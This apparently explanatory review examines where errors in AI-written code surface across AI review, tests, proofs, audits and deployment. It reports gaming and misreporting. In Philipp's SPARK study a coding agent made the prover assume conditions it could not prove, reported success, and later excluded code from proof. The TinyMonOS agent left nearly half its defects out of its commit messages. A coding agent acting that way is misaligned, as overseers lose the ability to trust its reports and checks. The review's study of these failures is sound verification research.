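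Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most patches are correct. Shen and colleagues count 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests as wrong. Out of 1,000 such patches, a reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong patches and rejects 9% of correct ones would reject 92 of the 167 wrong patches and 75 of the 833 correct ones. The 75 wrong patches it accepted would make up 9% of all accepted patches, roughly half the original rate, but almost half of its rejections would be mistakes. High effort may cause more false alarms than the 9% average, which would make the balance worse. The reviews cost about nine cents each for Opus 5.5 and half a cent for Haiku 5.5, so the main burden could be the time people spend on false alarms.

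The figures depend on what counts as wrong. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so a reviewer who had read only the issue could reasonably have accepted them. Without those 32, the study no longer supports its conclusions about how effort affects accuracy. Opus 5.5's memory may also have affected its verdicts, since it was more likely to accept wrong patches for issues whose official repair it could recall from training.

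A model reviewer's instructions also affect how often it rejects correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that asking a model to list every mismatch with the requirements, explain its decision and propose fixes can make it more likely to criticise correct code, or to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation.

### Does a model overlook its own mistakes?

A model that reviews its own program may misread the request the same way twice, as many of Luu's agents did when they audited their code. Song compared same-model and mixed reviews, but one model had written all the work, so the comparison could not show whether the second model helped because it was different or because it was better.

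In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models each serve as both writer and reviewer on 116 programming contest problems. The reviewer could not run any code. It read the problem and the draft, then submitted either the draft unchanged or a corrected version.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
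|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong programs, and Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of them. On the ten programs that Opus 4.7 got wrong, each reviewer fixed three. These results are easier to explain by Opus 4.7's greater skill than by any benefit of having a different model review the code. Opus 4.7 working alone also got slightly more problems right than it did by reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, at about half the cost.

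Letting the reviewer edit the code risks breaking correct programs, as GPT-5.5 did in 13 cases. A reviewer that could only accept or reject might have wrongly rejected all 13, but the author's correct code would have remained intact.

Contest problems state every requirement, but in ordinary work the code may break an unstated rule that the reviewer doesn't know, and switching to a different model may not help. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with small Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. The researchers then planted bugs that take knowledge of the field to recognise, and had four models from three families review the functions without a specification. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the subject and the model family.

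One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer questioned whether the input was sorted, didn't notice that the method was wrong and declared the function correct. A specification that named the right method would have given the reviewer something to compare the code with. A reviewer of the shop's program would likewise have to know that the owner wanted to reward customers for what they keep.

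## When the same programs pass through several layers, where do the errors surface?

Most studies test one kind of check at a time, but a few have sent the same code through several layers and recorded what each caught. Compilers and tests found many errors quickly, but some serious errors surfaced only when the code had to work with something its author had not written, such as another team's program or a real workload.

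### Tests and proofs on the same programs

Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write short functions in Lean for two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench, which supply formal specifications and tests. Each program went through up to four stages:

1. Lean type-checks the program, and the model gets up to three retries.
2. Lean runs the benchmark's tests on it.
3. The model gets up to 50 attempts to prove that the program meets its specification, and sees Lean's error messages between attempts.
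4. If they all fail, the model gets up to 50 attempts to prove the opposite, that some permitted input makes the program violate its specification.

| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed before testing | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
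| Passed the tests, undecided | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Total | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |

"Undecided" means that the model used up its attempts to prove the program correct and to prove it incorrect, not that the program is wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the undecided programs are probably correct, because the tasks are small and every program they inspected was correct. They report the number because a user has no machine-checked reason to trust or reject these programs.

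The row of zeros is also inconclusive because neither model was a strong prover. To refute a program, the model has to guess an input that exposes the fault, then prove that the specification allows the input and forbids the output. Opus 4.6 proved only 29 of the 142 Verina programs that passed their tests, whereas the newer prover from Ganguly and colleagues settled every program supplied with Verina. Those programs differ from the ones Opus 4.6 wrote, but a stronger prover would probably decide most of its 113 undecided programs and might refute a few.

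The escape formula requires the share of wrong programs that each layer catches, but these results barely narrow that share. Suppose all 10 of Opus 4.6's Verina programs that the tests rejected were wrong. If the 113 undecided programs are all correct, the tests caught every wrong program that reached them. If all 113 are wrong, the tests caught 10 out of 123, or 8%.

The same model's results also differed widely between the two benchmarks. Of the Opus 4.6 programs that reached the tests, 7% failed them on Verina and 50% on VeriBench, where the tasks are probably harder. A layer's rejection rate on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

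### 113 defects in an operating system

Errors can surface in more places in a larger project. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a small operating system that one Claude Sonnet 5 agent wrote from scratch, along with the assembler, C compiler and linker that build it. Ten other agents then read the full record of the session and listed every defect they could find. For each of the 113 defects in the system itself, they noted what first revealed it.

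| What revealed the defect | Defects |
|---|---|
| Building the system | 40 |
| The agent reading its own code | 34 |
| Automatic checks that start the system | 18 |
| Tests of the compiler and related tools | 11 |
| Running something by hand | 6 |
| Looking at a screenshot | 4 |

Most of the 40 build errors occurred because the new compiler did not yet support some feature of C. These were easy to notice because the build stopped. But 45 of the 113 defects produced no error message. In one, the assembler got the upper half of certain 64-bit values wrong. None of its tests used such a value, but the program that starts the operating system did, so the machine never started.

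Another defect made programs miscalculate array positions. They wrote each value to the wrong place, then read it back from the same place, so a test of this feature passed. The defect surfaced only when a program tried to read an array that Linux had written. A round-trip test of a compression program has the same weakness.

Another 12 defects were in the checks. Some of the agent's commands printed a success message even after an earlier step had failed, which misled the agent while it was looking for the cause of a problem.

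The agent mentioned only 59 of the 113 defects in its commit messages, the notes that accompany each saved version of the code, so a researcher relying on those messages would have missed almost half. The list of 113 may also be incomplete because language models compiled it from the full record, although a script checked their quotations and Monperrus reviewed a random sample.

### Proofs, published answers and other people's programs

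In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports on about 78,000 lines of security software in SPARK. Coding agents wrote nearly all of it, using GPT-5.5 at first and Claude Opus 4.8 later. The software includes encryption methods and secure communication protocols. SPARK's prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions it had to check. For some of the simpler encryption methods, this showed that the code computes the right function. For the newer methods, designed to resist quantum computers, and for most of the protocol code, it ruled out only run-time errors such as reading past the end of an array.

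Philipp added three other kinds of automatic check. Known-answer tests compare the program's output with values published alongside a standard. Interoperability tests connect the program to independently written software, such as OpenSSH. Timing checks look for operations that take longer with some secret values than with others, since an attacker could use the difference to work out the secret.

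The known-answer tests exposed a defect in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption method that comes in several sizes. The code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The proof succeeded and the tests for the smallest size passed, but the tests for the larger sizes failed. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, although the proof covered only run-time errors and so had no rule about how many bits to pack.

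Interoperability testing caught a defect in an agent's implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer. The program combines four pieces of data to create its encryption keys, and the agent had put two of them in the wrong order. The proof succeeded and the opening exchange with OpenSSH worked, because that part does not depend on those keys, but the first encrypted message failed. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed the swap.

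Philipp names no defect that the timing checks caught. The checks are still necessary, because a proof that a program returns the right answer does not establish how long the program takes to run.

Only a human noticed that an agent had evaded the prover. When the agent could not prove some conditions, it added statements that made the prover assume them, then reported success. Philipp's instructions now forbid this, but the agent later excluded code from the proof in many places instead. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

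Philipp does not count the defects that each layer caught, so these cases cannot show which layer caught the most. But the known-answer and interoperability tests did find defects that remained after every proof had succeeded.

### Seventeen rounds of checking against a specification

Sometimes there is no published answer or second program to compare with. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to a coding tool with about 718,000 lines of code. Closing a panel in the tool used to stop the AI request running in it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue and the panel to reconnect to it when reopened, with no text lost or repeated. The existing tests did not cover this behaviour because it was new.

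An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol first wrote a specification, then compared it with the existing code in 14 rounds and made about 85 corrections before writing the new code. The change affected 189 files, and no human reviewed the code.

The errors reported by the compiler, type checker and unit tests took less than an hour to fix. The agent then compared the code with the specification in 17 further rounds, each in a fresh session, and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm counts ambiguities and departures from the planned structure as well as bugs, so users might not have noticed all 116.

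The number of corrections did not fall steadily. Round 5 produced only 2, but the next three rounds produced 7, 8 and 13. Round 15 produced 10, after three rounds with 4 each. A team that stopped after round 5 would have missed 62 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when two rounds in a row produced no corrections, but that could also mean that the model could not detect the errors that remained. The agent also wrote the specification, so these rounds could not reveal anything it had misunderstood about the request.

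Nobody ran the program until all 17 rounds were over. Abenhaïm, whose company makes the agent, then observed no bugs on the first run or in about thirty later sessions. This is encouraging, but because the rounds came first, it is impossible to tell how many of the 116 problems would have shown up in a few minutes of ordinary use.

### A build tool that could hardly build anything

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) describe a project in which real use exposed far more errors than repeated auditing had. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten Linux utilities from the manuals. Agents turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, wrote the program, and audited it in fresh sessions.

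One of the utilities was `make`, which builds other software by following a file of instructions. The new version passed all its agent-written tests and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers then tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other projects, including PostgreSQL and SQLite. These attempts exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to fix.

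The new version of `less`, which displays text one screen at a time, accepted 11 options that did nothing. They remained after four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that it had any effect.

Audits also introduced mistakes. The manual for the search tool `grep` says that a negative limit on the number of matching lines means no limit. One audit concluded that the program should reject negative limits, and an agent made the change. The next audit rechecked the manual and reversed the change. A count of corrections like Abenhaïm's can therefore include some that made the program worse and others that only undid earlier mistakes.

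Shafique and colleagues also ran fuzz tests on both the AI versions and the human-written originals. They found 19 distinct failures in the originals and 5 in the AI versions, three of which came from human-written libraries that the originals also use. But the tests counted only crashes and hangs, so they could not detect missing features, and leaving out a feature can even lower the failure count. For example, the original `dash`, a program that runs typed commands, crashed on an unusual nested command, while the AI version reported a syntax error because it does not support that kind of nesting.

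### Comparing the counts

| Code | Build, type checks and tests | Proof | Review or audit | Running the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina programs by Opus 4.6 | 37 failed before the tests and 10 failed them | None proved wrong, 113 undecided | Not a stage | Not a stage |
| TinyMonOS | 51 defects | Not used | 34 defects | 28 defects, including manual runs and screenshots |
| SPARK software | Wrong FrodoKEM encoding | Every condition proved | Assumptions that silenced the prover | Wrong order in SSH keys |
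| Abenhaïm's refactoring | Under an hour of fixes | Not used | 116 corrections | No bugs observed |
| AI-written `make` | All agent-written tests passed | Not used | More than 20 audits | About a week of further fixes |

The rows use different units, so adding them up would be meaningless. Each entry also depends on the order of the checks, because it records where an error first surfaced, not which other layers could have caught it. Starting TinyMonOS might have revealed many of the defects that stopped the build, but it had to build before it could start. The table also omits errors that nobody has found.

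None of these projects had a control group. `make` shows that passing tests and 20 audits do not guarantee a usable program, but one case cannot show how often this happens. It is also unclear whether Abenhaïm's method caused his success, because nobody attempted the same change in another way. People may also be more likely to publish a project that worked. To measure what a layer adds, researchers would have to run similar projects with and without it and judge all the results by the same independent standard.

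In the *FeatureArc* benchmark (2026), agents add features in stages, building on their own earlier code. Among new features that passed the agent's own tests, 28.7% failed the hidden tests when the previous stage had succeeded, and 75.5% failed when it had not. An error that escapes one round of checks may therefore make the next round's results less reliable, although harder projects could also explain some of the difference.

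*FeatureArc* also found that compiling the hidden tests with the agents' code exposed errors that the agents' own builds had missed. Of the 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests, 236 (18.1%) failed because the tests did not compile with the agent's code. Many of these agents had left out a function or given it the wrong kind of input. About three quarters of the missing names were in the current specification or an earlier one. So an agent's code can compile by itself but not with other code that uses the specified names.

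### Deployment as a layer

The last chance to find an error is after release. Krentsel and colleagues propose an outer loop around the usual cycle of writing and checking code. When the people responsible reject something the program does, the team keeps the evidence, works out what has to change, revises it, reruns the checks and releases the new version gradually.

Suppose the shop bills the customer who returned goods $81 instead of $90. Correcting only that invoice would leave the cause in place for the next version. The program follows the written rule, so the team has to revise the rule so that the discount depends on what the customer keeps, and it should add a test for this order. If the program had given a discount at exactly $100, the team would correct the code and add a test for that total. If the live shop had sent totals in cents, the team would have to correct its assumptions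 about the inputs.

Gradual release limits how many customers an error affects. Krentsel and colleagues suggest four stages, which in the shop would mean:

1. running the program on recorded orders;
2. running it on live orders without using its prices;
3. using its prices for a small group of customers;
4. extending it to everybody, with a tested way to go back.

If the old invoices had treated returns correctly, the first stage would reveal the $9 difference before anyone received a wrong invoice. Otherwise, somebody has to notice that the price is wrong.

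Krentsel and colleagues also recommend monitors that check important requirements and assumptions while the program runs. They warn that a monitor based on the same documents as the program can have the same omissions. A monitor that applied the shop's original rule would approve the $81 invoice.

Code can pass earlier checks and then do damage quickly. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) describes a case in which a language model moved some code to another file and changed `break` to `continue`. In a loop, `break` ends the loop and `continue` skips to the next pass. Both are valid in the same place, so a compiler would accept either, but the change created an infinite loop that crashed the system.

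The other failure, in February 2026, affected Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that Moonwell valued a token called cbETH at just over a dollar when its market price was about $2,200. People and automated traders exploited the error, which left Moonwell with $1.78 million in bad debt. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the error came from a pull request that Claude Opus 4.6 co-authored. Checking the new price against the market price before using it would have exposed the error.

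It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to AI. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that a senior developer could have made the same mistake, and Moonwell had lost almost $3.7 million through another pricing error in November 2025. Tech Brew's *a vibe check for ai coding* (2026) covers a more disputed case, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly caused several outages that Amazon blamed on human error. Such incidents cannot show whether AI-written code fails more often than human-written code unless we also know how much of each is in use.

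Monitoring can fail too. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a healthcare platform that a person with no formal training in software engineering built and ran with coding agents. She could try out a page to see whether it worked, but she could not see whether a backup was usable. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened but did not check that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so it would show 100% if 90 of 100 checks passed and the other ten never ran.

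The operator turned confirmed failures into new tests and instructions for later sessions. She did not trust a test merely because it passed, so the tests were checked by deliberately recreating particular failures. The most harmful incident came from a monitor that could act on its own classifications. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, disrupting the service. If the monitor had only been able to alert the operator, the same error would have caused a false alarm.
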